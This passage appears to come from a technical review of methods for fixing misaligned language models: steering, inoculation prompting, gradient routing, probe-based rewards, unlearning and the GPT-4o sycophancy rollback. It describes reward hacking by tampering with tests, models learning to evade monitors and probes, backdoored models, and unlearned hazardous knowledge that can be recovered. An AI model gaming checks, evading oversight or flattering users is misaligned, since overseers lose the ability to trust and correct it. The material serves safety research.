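Steering away from the toxic persona was a less complete repair, almost eliminating misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described a better edit, based on a feature that the harmful training had weakened. This feature is most active where the assistant's reply begins. Strengthening it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model, close to what retraining achieved. However, the steering was strong, at 0.4 times the typical length of the activation vector, and applied to every token. It also made answers clear,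 neutral and practical, while steering the opposite way made them creative and whimsical, so the edit might make the model worse at writing poems.

The diagnosis was more useful as an early warning. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the 44 prompts revealed misalignment only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts but had become more deceptive on other tests. Wang and colleagues caution that this was an easy case, because they already knew about the misbehavior and were comparing a model before and after a short, narrow round of training.

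The fix may also be less thorough than it looked. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common fixes, including later training on harmless data, can leave a model that passes the standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt contains certain cues. OpenAI's result of about 0% therefore applies only to the 44 prompts, and the model might still misbehave on a prompt that resembles the harmful training data.

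### Removing a concept during training, or supplying it

A developer who knows which features are responsible for a fault can try to prevent it during training instead of fixing it afterwards. In 2025 Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) for this purpose. They find directions in the model's activations, inspect them to decide which represent unwanted concepts, and ablate those directions throughout fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they use the model without the ablation.

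The ablation also affects what the model learns. During training, the layers above receive h′ = h − (h·v)v instead of h. If g is the gradient of the training loss with respect to h′, then the gradient with respect to h is

g − (g·v)v

This gradient has no component along v, so it doesn't encourage the layers below to write more of the unwanted concept. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters. It requires an SAE for each model and a person to interpret the features, and nobody had tested it across the wider range of models in that study, which goes up to 671 billion parameters. The paper proposes stopping the fine-tuning earlier as a much simpler baseline.

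Preventative steering adds a persona vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), researchers describe a trait in ordinary language, collect answers with and without it, and subtract the mean activations of the second set from those of the first. They keep the vector from the layer where steering works best. Suppose that fitting the harmful data would push the model's activations 4 units along the persona vector. If researchers add those 4 units during training, the model can fit the data without changing in that direction, and the activations return to where they started when the vector is removed. If researchers add only 3 units, training still pushes the model to learn the remaining one.

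These methods can look like roundabout ways of deleting the unwanted part of each weight update. Goodfire's example of math solutions in a pirate's voice shows why simple deletion fails. Suppose that the model's score for pirate words is

s = a + 0.3b

where a is activity along the labelled pirate direction and b is activity along another direction that overlaps with it slightly. The training data reward a score of 3. Without interference, training mostly raises a. If a developer deletes every update to a, the data still reward a higher s, so training raises b until it reaches 10, and the model talks like a pirate anyway. The deletion removes one way of learning the habit but leaves the reason to learn it.

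*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) tests a stricter version that allows updates only in directions learned from a small amount of clean training. The restriction substantially delayed reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting flaws in how developers score it. Based on the pirate example, we would expect a delay if the restriction makes the bad solution slower to learn but still possible.

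CAFT also leaves the model other ways to learn a trait. It probably works on emergent misalignment because a model can learn to write insecure code without adopting a malicious character, so training puts little pressure on it to learn that character another way. Pirate talk, however, appears in every training example, so the model has to learn it to fit the data. Preventative steering should work better in that case because it supplies the pirate talk during training, and the model no longer has to learn it.

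### Inoculation prompting

Developers can get a similar effect without looking inside the model. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the harmful training examples and left it out when they used the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, training on them pushes the model less toward becoming malicious in general. The same instruction substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings, and the models still learned the narrow task.

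*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports the effect in GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a drop from about 20% to about 3%. *Conditional misalignment* cites a 75–90% reduction in a reinforcement learning experiment. These results are in the same range as CAFT's, although the models and data differ. In a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues point out that their method is simpler than CAFT, gradient routing or preventative steering because it changes only the prompts.

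The weakness of inoculation prompting is that the model may learn to be malicious when it sees the instruction. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes evidence that restoring the instruction, or even paraphrasing it, brings the broader misalignment back. Interpretability can help check for this, even though inoculation prompting does not use it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt tends to revive more of the suppressed behavior when its activations are closer to those produced by the original instruction. A tester could use this to choose which prompts to try. It is less clear whether models trained with CAFT or preventative steering have hidden triggers of this kind. *Conditional misalignment* does not test preventative steering, because companies do not commonly use it.

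### Gradient routing

Another approach decides in advance where in the network a model will learn something, so that developers can remove it later. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, label some of the training data and let those examples update only a chosen part of the network. If a is a layer's output and m is a mask of ones and zeros for a given example, the layer passes on

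m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a)

The function stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient, so the model's output doesn't change. The model learns from that example only where m is 1. After training, the researchers ablate the chosen part. They don't need to analyze the network, because they decide what the part is for before training.

Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, gradient routing worked better than deleting the labelled stories and training from scratch. They attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Once the part of the network chosen to learn about forests has done so, it also helps predict unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network learns less about forests. However, gradient routing made the model worse at predicting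 other stories. When all the forest stories were labelled, deleting them and training from scratch gave the most robust removal.

They also routed 20 words related to virology into one region of a model with 700 million parameters, then removed the region. After brief retraining, including on two virology texts, the effect was selective but small. Perplexity (roughly, the number of words the model is choosing between) was about 20% higher than at the start on dangerous biology texts and 3% higher on ordinary ones.

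Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied gradient routing to reward hacking. Their method, GRAFT, adds two sets of neurons to an existing model, one to keep and one to discard. A monitor checks the model's answers for cheating. Flagged answers update only the neurons to discard, and the rest update both sets. Some extra training on a task with no opportunity to cheat keeps the model working after the discarded neurons are removed.

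In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game in which the model writes a solution and returns the code that tests it. The model can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing a rule from the test, or by substituting an easier problem. Their monitor caught only the first kind of cheating. Without intervention, the model replaced the test on most attempts. When the researchers penalized flagged answers, it stopped replacing the test but removed the rule on about 26% of attempts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

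With GRAFT, the full model cheated on up to 38% of attempts, but the rate fell almost to zero once the researchers removed the extra neurons. In a version of the game that did not allow cheating, the remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers trained both sets of neurons on every answer and then removed the same set, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts, so the routing mattered. Inoculation prompting and preventative steering reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and those models solved fewer problems. In a variant where only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.

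This is the best head-to-head comparison of these methods, and it favors a fix that controls where the model learns. However, the monitor was artificial, and the researchers chose its blind spot. They also gave the model some examples of cheating beforehand so it would find the hacks more consistently. In a larger test, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on another model's programming work, which included cheating. The resulting model never cheated, even when prompted to, and solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

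### Rewarding a model with its own features

Goodfire used interpretability to supply the reward itself. In *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false statements in long answers about subjects such as biology and law. Checking every claim with a strong model and a web search would have been expensive, so they trained probes to predict the result of the check from Gemma's activations.

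One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma, in a separate context, writes a response that maintains, retracts or corrects it. Two further probes estimate whether a retraction or correction has dealt with the error. Their score, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance, becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. During training, these reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the response.

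The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims in the first place. Another 13 came directly from retractions and corrections, and 35 came from including these in the answer, which led the model to make fewer false claims afterward. Most of the improvement therefore depends on running the probes whenever someone uses the model. The 58% figure also requires the model to write 32 responses to each flagged claim, with the probes helping to choose the best one.

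The monitor provided much of the benefit without any reinforcement learning. The original Gemma, with the same monitor and with its own corrections placed in the answer, achieved a reduction of around 31%. When the system chose the best of 256 responses from the original model, using the probes led to a successful response nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's own written ratings. Computing the rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search.

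Side effects were small. The trained model still made about 63 factual claims per answer, and most benchmark scores barely changed, although its score on one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Gemini rated its answers above the original model's 50.9% of the time. The main gap is that Prasad and colleagues did not train a second model on rewards from Gemini or an ordinary reward model, so their results show that probe rewards are usable and take little compute, but not that they teach factual accuracy better than rewards based on the text. Gemini also labelled the data for the probes and graded the final answers, so any systematic mistakes it makes could affect both.

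### Tracing a behavior to the training data

Interpretability can also guide training before it starts. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a Goodfire study from June 2026, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues tried to predict what a model would learn from Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. For each pair, they compared which SAE features were active in the preferred and the rejected answer. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reward model, and measured how its features had changed. Predictions for the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9), while predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%.

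The predictions revealed faults that few people would think to test for. Some pairs trained the model to praise users who proposed nonsensical theories of physics. *Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's summary of the study, also describes a cluster of pairs that favored fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. More seriously, in some Dolci pairs the preferred answer complied with a harmful request, and models trained on Dolci refused fewer such requests. Ai2, which makes Dolci and the OLMo models, notes that Goodfire could trace faults to individual pairs because the data, intermediate models and training recipes are all public.

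To compare ways of preventing these faults, Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result about training with a reward. If π₀ is the original model, r is the reward and β controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one, the ideal result of training is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Suppose that β is 1 and that raters' tastes add 0.7 to the reward of any answer with a table. Training then multiplies the odds of a table by e^0.7, or about 2. A developer can cancel this with reward shaping, which subtracts a weighted score s for the unwanted concept to make the reward r − λs. The developer can also filter out data that favors tables, steer the model towards tables during training, or ask for tables in an inoculation prompt. All four methods aim to remove the training pressure to learn the habit.

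The researchers tried to reduce five formatting habits one at a time, including bold text, emojis and tables, and compared each result with ordinary DPO and with the model before DPO. Reward shaping and filtering at the level of tokens worked best, but nearly every method also reduced habits it was not aimed at. This is expected from the formula, because if the score s rises for bold text as well as tables, subtracting it discourages both. Using scores from SAE features was more selective but removed less of the target habit.

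Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones, and this held for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Bhalla and colleagues dropped inoculation prompting from that experiment because they could not get consistent improvements from it, so the method's success on emergent misalignment may not carry over to ordinary preference data.

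Four narrower faults, including the flattery about physics, were harder to fix. The best intervention reduced each of them on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the habit of inventing web links on sensitive topics. Filtering out the questionable fan fiction did not fully remove the habit, perhaps because earlier training had already taught it. Diagnosing the faults was therefore more reliable than fixing them, as it had been with emergent misalignment.

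That study mostly compares interpretability methods with one another. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* compares one with two other ways of choosing which training data to remove, a language model and a gradient-based method. It studies OLMo 2 7B, which learned during DPO to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between compliant answers and refusals, then ranked 378,000 preference pairs by how closely they matched this direction. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than removing the same number chosen by either alternative. Both alternatives did better than the interpretability method when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs, instead of removing them,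 reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly lowered math performance.

Goodfire puts the cost of ranking the data at $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To build it, the researchers generated 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 answers to each from each of two models, both with and without the formatting instruction. A language model then scored all of the roughly 3.2 million answers. The method therefore saves money only if developers can build the probe more cheaply or reuse it many times.

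### Whether models learn to evade the signal

The main objection to this kind of training is that a model may learn to evade the interpretability tool without changing its behavior. Suppose a probe detects 90% of a model's lies and training penalizes each detected lie. Lying half as often would halve the model's penalty, but switching entirely to the kinds of lie the probe misses would eliminate the penalty without reducing the lying. Gradient descent favors whichever change lowers the penalty most easily. If that change is evasion, the model keeps its fault and the developer loses a way to detect it. The loss would be serious for Amodei's plan, which relies on interpretability as an independent check after training.

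Some of the earlier experiments support this worry. In Ward and colleagues' arithmetic game, penalizing the cheating that a monitor could detect taught the model to cheat in a way the monitor could not detect. That monitor read the model's answers, but one that read its activations would create the same incentive. Bhalla and colleagues found a related effect inside a network. They tried to strengthen refusals by steering the model as it trained on preferred answers, and afterwards the steering vector had less influence on refusals. A vector recomputed from the trained model was also weaker than the original had been before training, though the drop was smaller. Steering on the rejected answers instead largely avoided the problem.

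Goodfire accepts that naive training against a probe fails, because the model can evade the probe by representing falsehoods differently. Its first response is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model. The copy's representations stay fixed, so the model in training can influence the score only through the text it writes. To fool the probe, it would have to write misleading text that still gets good ratings for clarity and relevance.

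The evidence from *Features as Rewards* is encouraging. Gemini, used as an outside grader, confirmed that hallucinations had fallen, so the model had not merely learned to score well on the probes. The reward probes also chose equally good corrections when they used the trained model's activations instead of the frozen copy's, although this check used a single training run. The probe that flags false claims still worked on the trained model. About 85% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56% of all false claims. Goodfire says the method has kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning to correct errors was easier than fooling the probe in this case, but concede that more training could change this.

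Goodfire's second reply is to use different tools for training and testing. Faster tools such as SAEs could guide training, and slower ones, such as AI agents that investigate a network, could check the result. Goodfire calls this hypothetical and admits that the tools may share assumptions about how networks represent things, in which case a model that evades one may evade the others. Letting developers choose which parts of each update to keep does not fully avoid the problem either, because someone has to label the parts correctly, and training can still act through any they miss.

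GRAFT avoids some of this pressure by keeping the monitor out of the reward. An answer gets the same reward whether or not it is flagged, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating, and the monitor determines only which neurons learn from the answer. GRAFT worked with a monitor that missed two of the three kinds of cheating. It might also work with a probe in place of the monitor, but Ward and colleagues tested only monitors that read the output.

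None of these experiments trained a model against a probe for deception. A model that corrects its factual errors has no particular reason to hide them, but a deceptive model might already represent its intentions in ways that a probe misses, and training could reinforce whatever the probe missed. To test this directly, researchers could give a model a known deceptive habit, train one copy against a probe and another on outputs alone, then check both for the habit with a tool that wasn't used in training.

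## Studies of what training changes inside a model

When a model stops misbehaving after training, the training may have removed the mechanism behind the fault or only taught the model not to use it. Users see the same answers either way until someone trains the model again, compresses it, or tries a prompt that the training did not cover. Much of the evidence comes from unlearning, which means making a model forget chosen information, such as a person's private details or how to attack computer networks.

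### How a network can hide what it still represents

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies the question in very small networks that report which attributes an input has. The researchers train each network to stop reporting attribute B while still reporting attribute A. In some of the networks, A and B lie in opposite directions along a single axis. As a simplified version, let h be 1 when the input has A and −1 when it has B, and let the outputs be

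A output = max(0, h + c)

B output = max(0, −h + d)

With c and d both 0, an input with B gives a B output of 1. Lowering d to −1 makes the B output 0 for every input, but h is still −1 whenever B is present, so raising d again restores the B output. Ablation sets h to 0, which leaves later layers no information about B but also erases the information about A.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a more general argument using information theory. Let S be the sensitive fact, H the model's internal activations and Y the output computed from them. Then

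I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; H)

where I(S; Y) is the number of bits that Y reveals about S. Suppose that S is one of two equally likely answers, which takes one bit to store. A model can hold that bit in H and still reply "I don't know" every time, so that Y reveals nothing. A low test score therefore puts no upper limit on what the activations contain. The paper also derives a minimum for what they retain, but that minimum depends only on the layers that produce H. Training can change those layers too, so only experiments can show whether it removes the information.

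### Early evidence that training leaves old abilities in place

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues used a tool that turns a program into a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Their program counted how often one letter, such as a, appeared in a string, and they fine-tuned the network to count a different letter, such as b. In some of the fine-tuning data, the new letter appeared a fixed number of times more often than the old one. If the difference is 2, a string with three a's has five b's, so the network can keep counting a's and add 2. A network that does this gives wrong answers on strings without this pattern.

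Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If f is the old ability, the fine-tuned network computes g(f(x)), where g can be as simple as "add 2". They also trained small networks on artificial grammars, so that the networks learned their abilities from data. Removing a few weights or neurons could make a network use its old ability again, and a linear probe could still recover the old answers from its activations. A few steps of training on some of the original data also restored the old ability. Tests on a model trained on simple children's stories supported these results. However, the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves, and they studied only fine-tuning with learning rates 10 to 1,000 times lower than in the original training.

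*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024) examines how preference training with DPO makes GPT-2 less toxic. The researchers located neurons whose output vectors promote toxic words, then trained the model. The training hardly changed those vectors, but it shifted the activations that reach the neurons, so the neurons fired less. When the researchers increased these neurons' activations, the model became toxic again, which showed that the training had bypassed the toxic features without deleting them.

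*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared the outputs of safety-trained chat models with those of their original versions, one token at a time, and found that the models' predictions differed mostly over the first few tokens. Once a model has written "I cannot", almost any likely continuation is a refusal, so there is little for training to change after that. If a model begins a harmful answer instead of refusing, safety training does much less to stop the rest of it. Qi and colleagues then trained models on answers that start harmfully and switch to a refusal, which made the safety training harder to defeat. Behavioral training can therefore affect more than the first few tokens if its examples require it.

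Training that adds an ability also seems to build on what is already in the model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* studied how models keep track of objects described in a text, and found that fine-tuning on math strengthened a mechanism the original model already had. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues in which training after pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text) left facts stored largely where they had been.

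Some safety training also acts through relatively few neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that restoring the activations of only about 5% of neurons recovered over 90% of the safety performance. The neurons that mattered most for safety overlapped heavily with those that mattered for helpfulness, but the two required different activation patterns. Deleting a shared neuron would damage both, while training can make it activate differently depending on the request.

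### Comparing neurons before and after training

The second part of Shone and Dunlap's work, from November 2026, compares each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing, which Anthropic likens to a code diff. A neuron with activation a and output vector w adds aw to the residual stream. If fine-tuning changes these to a′ and w′, the neuron's contribution changes by

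a′w′ − aw = (a′ − a)w + a′(w′ − w)

The first term is a change in how strongly the neuron fires, and the second is a change in what it writes. If a toxic neuron's activation falls from 2 to 0.5 while w stays the same, the neuron contributes 1.5w less but keeps its old function. Shone and Dunlap studied models with backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits passed on through seemingly unrelated data. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' result and with the persona features that OpenAI found behind emergent misalignment.

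Reuse makes the fine-tuned model easier to inspect, because a description of a neuron in the original model should still apply. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and the J-lens, which translates a neuron's output into words the model might produce. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons without labelled examples. These neurons steered models about as well as trained vectors. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

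*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes a blind audit that tested the comparison. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 fine-tuned models, 58 with a hidden behavior and 10 without, and didn't tell it what they had been trained to do. When Claude saw only outputs, it identified the behavior in 40% of its attempts on the 58 models. Letting it also steer each model along the largest directions of change from fine-tuning raised this to 61%, and adding neuron readings raised it to 75%.

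One model brought up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. No audit prompt mentioned that year, so the behavior never appeared during the audit, but the auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts. This is a clear advantage over testing outputs. The overall 75% is harder to generalize to real faults, because narrow fine-tuning on a single behavior can leave unusually clear traces. Opus 5.5 also judged the answers.

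### What unlearning leaves behind

Shone and Dunlap then examined 23 public models that had been trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. The standard test for such models, WMDP-cyber, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. According to 新智元, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters A to D and compared the probability each model gave to the text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

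"Most" is a stricter standard than it may seem. Suppose that the original model scored 45% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest. If k is the share it knew,

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.45

so k is about 27%, and about 41% of its right answers were lucky guesses. If it forgot nothing but guessed afresh on those, it would rank the right answer first only about 70% of the time. If it forgot everything, it would still do so 25% of the time. A score of 50% would then mean that it had kept more than half of its knowledge. In practice some wrong answers are easy to rule out from their wording, which would raise all these scores. The test also measures whether a model recognizes an answer, which is easier than producing one.

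The researchers found two ways in which training hid the knowledge. One works like a backdoor triggered by text about cybersecurity, which scrambles the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test seem to work this way, so a developer who picks the method with the lowest score may be picking the one that hides the knowledge best. The other blocks the answer near the output. The right answer seems to form in the middle layers, and then neurons that are active on all kinds of text suppress it. These neurons now fire 3 to 50 times as strongly, or more.

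Partly undoing these changes gave further evidence that the knowledge was still there. In two of the methods, removing one overall shift in the activations raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some of the suppressed answers. The restored neurons are unlikely to have contained the knowledge themselves if a few dozen restore many different answers, because in Shone and Dunlap's tests on ordinary facts, deleting a single fact usually required disabling between 44 and 273 neurons. A model that had lost the neurons for who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* named Borges instead of García Márquez, which is closer to real forgetting because the model answered from the clues it still had.

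Deeb and Roger had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 without looking inside the models. According to 新智元, they retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then asked about others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on those returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The retraining had not supplied these answers, so the weights must still have contained them. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) used SAEs to test whether researchers could restore the information in the middle layers, and likewise found that most of the approximate unlearning methods it tested only suppressed the information.

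Some training may go further if it continues for long enough. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examined models between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θᵤ, given by

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθᵤ

As t rose from 0 to 1, the models first stopped repeating the target text word for word but stayed fairly competent on its content, which faded later. Training that stops as soon as the text disappears may therefore stop too early. But the content score is also based on outputs, so its later fall could reflect more thorough suppression.

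### Applying the same test to edits

Interpretability-based edits would have a clear advantage if they removed what training only hides. Belinkov describes two such methods in the talk *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*. One translates the output of selected neurons into words, weakens the sensitive words, and writes the result back into the weights without gradient descent. The other uses SAE features to isolate an unwanted behavior, such as explaining how to make a virus, and fine-tunes the model not to activate those features.

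Interpretability-guided training, the second method, depends on the SAE having found every form of the behavior. In the small network described above, lowering d suppressed one output, but h still carried the information. Fine-tuning against labelled features could likewise leave the knowledge in unlabelled directions. The fair test would be Deeb and Roger's, which retrains the edited model on some of the deleted facts and checks whether others return.

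A targeted edit might last longer partly because it may survive compression. To make a model cheaper to run, developers often compress it by storing its weights as 4-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. Suppose the permitted values near a weight are 0.3 and 0.4, and unlearning moved the weight from 0.31 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so compression erases the change. Unlearning often spreads small changes over many weights to protect other abilities, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing methods fail under 4-bit compression. Its method, MANSU, first traces the circuit behind the hazardous knowledge and aims for changes that survive rounding. MANSU did meaningfully better than the alternatives in the paper's tests, but the paper does not call it a complete solution. The tests used only multiple-choice questions, which can be misleading, as Shone and Dunlap's results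 show.

Backdoors are a harder problem because the fault does not appear in ordinary outputs. In 2024 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that models trained to be secretly malicious kept some of that behavior through safety training. The company later found that simple probes could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to turn this kind of detection into a repair on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along the probe direction worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model would not know the trigger. *Ghost Hunt* also found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage that steering does to written answers.

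So far, studies have not shown that edits remove more than training does. Like training, the factual edits discussed earlier overrode the old answer, and later training could weaken them. An exact ablation comes closer to removal because it makes one direction unreadable, but it removes only what the model stores along that direction.

### Keeping the knowledge out, or where it can be cut out

Leaving data out of pretraining avoids the question of what knowledge remains after removal, because a fact the model never learned cannot remain in it. Cloud and colleagues found that leaving out forest stories worked better than gradient routing when all of those stories were labelled. Anthropic has experimented with filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its pretraining data. However, the protection depends on how much of the data the filter catches.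 A model may also infer missing facts from related ones, or a user may supply them in the prompt.

Developers can also let the model learn the knowledge in parameters that they can later remove. Anthropic published work on confining dangerous knowledge this way in December 2025. In July 2026 it described modules that developers can switch on or off, so that one model could serve both trusted biologists and the public. Removing a module destroys the knowledge stored in it. The remaining risk is that some of the knowledge leaked into other parameters during training, though absorption of the kind seen in gradient routing may reduce that risk.

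These methods generally require training a model from scratch, so they are poorly suited to fixing a fault that users find after release. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to avoid starting over by moving hazardous knowledge that a model already has into removable experts. The paper argues that ordinary unlearning is fragile because it changes parameters that general abilities also depend on. It cites Doshi and Stickland, who found that even fine-tuning on unrelated data restored knowledge that unlearning had supposedly removed. Moving the knowledge is harder than confining it from the start, because any copy left elsewhere in the model survives when the developer discards the expert.

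Completely filtering the training data comes closest to removal, followed by confinement during training, and then by changes to a finished model, whether through training or editing. The first two methods suit knowledge better than dispositions. A developer can leave out articles about nerve agents, but flattery appears in novels, reviews and ordinary emails, which the model needs to learn how people write.

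### When suppression may be enough

Most people use models through a website or an app and cannot change the weights, so for them a behavior that returns only after retraining is gone in practice. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks unlearning by the attackers it can withstand. At the lowest level, the model does not produce the unlearned content under ordinary prompts. The highest level, true forgetting, would have to withstand an attacker with full access to the weights, which the survey describes as an open problem for large models. A developer who never releases the weights does not need to reach that level.

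With dispositions, suppression may even be preferable to removal. A novelist may want dialogue for a shameless flatterer, and a teacher may want an example of a misleading argument. A model that had lost the ability to flatter or mislead could not help them well, and it might also be worse at recognizing flattery. The developer wants to change when the model uses the ability, so that it does not flatter its users.

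But prompts alone can sometimes recover suppressed information. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study in which models passed standard tests of forgetting but did less well when the researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) puts the highest recovery rate at 84.3% of tests. A user who cannot retrain the model may therefore still be able to recover the information.

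Developers also retrain and compress their own models, and either step can weaken a suppression even when users cannot modify the weights. The developer of a hosted chatbot can test for flattery after each update and accept an occasional relapse. A relapse is harder to accept for hazardous knowledge in a model with public weights, because one successful recovery is enough to expose the knowledge and the developer cannot recall the copies.

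### What inspection can miss

Finding a fact in a model's activations can show that the model still has it, but a model may also retain a fact that the test fails to find. Nine of the 23 unlearned models did not rank the right answer first on most of the questions whose answers they had known. These models may have lost more knowledge than the others, or they may still store it in a form that this test cannot detect. SAEs lose part of every activation, and a neuron comparison can miss a mechanism that depends on small changes in thousands of neurons. A failed attempt to recover the knowledge is also inconclusive, because a stronger attempt might succeed.

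Inspection can also give false positives. A powerful probe may get its answer from the words of the question, as the medical probe described earlier may have done, so a positive result must be compared with the result from a model that never had the knowledge. Such a model is easy to train at small scale but very expensive to train at the size of a commercial system.

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) point out that examining only the repaired model cannot show which of its features the repair introduced. Comparing it with the original helps, but any round of training changes many things at once. They propose placebo controls, which would show whether a difference is specific to the repair or a side effect of training in general. For example, a developer who trained a model to flatter less could fine-tune a second copy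 of the original on the same amount of unrelated text and disregard any change that appears in both. They would also require a causal test, in which reversing the change proposed as the explanation selectively restores the old behavior.

Even when a repair passes this test, the developer has confirmed only one mechanism. The model may have a second route to the same behavior that was inactive, both before and after the repair, on every prompt the developer tried. Comparing two models on ordinary prompts would not reveal a dormant backup like those behind the Hydra effect.

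## Evidence from frontier models before and after release

OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several repairs to faults they found in commercial models. The repairs differ most in how well the companies could check the result. Unlike researchers who plant a fault in a small model, a company that finds one in a commercial model doesn't know what a successful repair should remove, and it may have only days to act.

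### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The usual checks missed this behavior, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The model did well on the standard test prompts, and the small group of users who tried it before the launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers had found the model slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the favorable results over their judgment.

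In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Testing each new reward separately can miss such a problem. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and two new rewards each give the flattering answer 2 points more. If only one new reward is used, with 20% of the total weight, the honest answer still scores higher by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If both are used, with 20% each, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points.

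By Sunday, April 27, user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring had made the fault clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It then started adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised changes to training and the system prompt.

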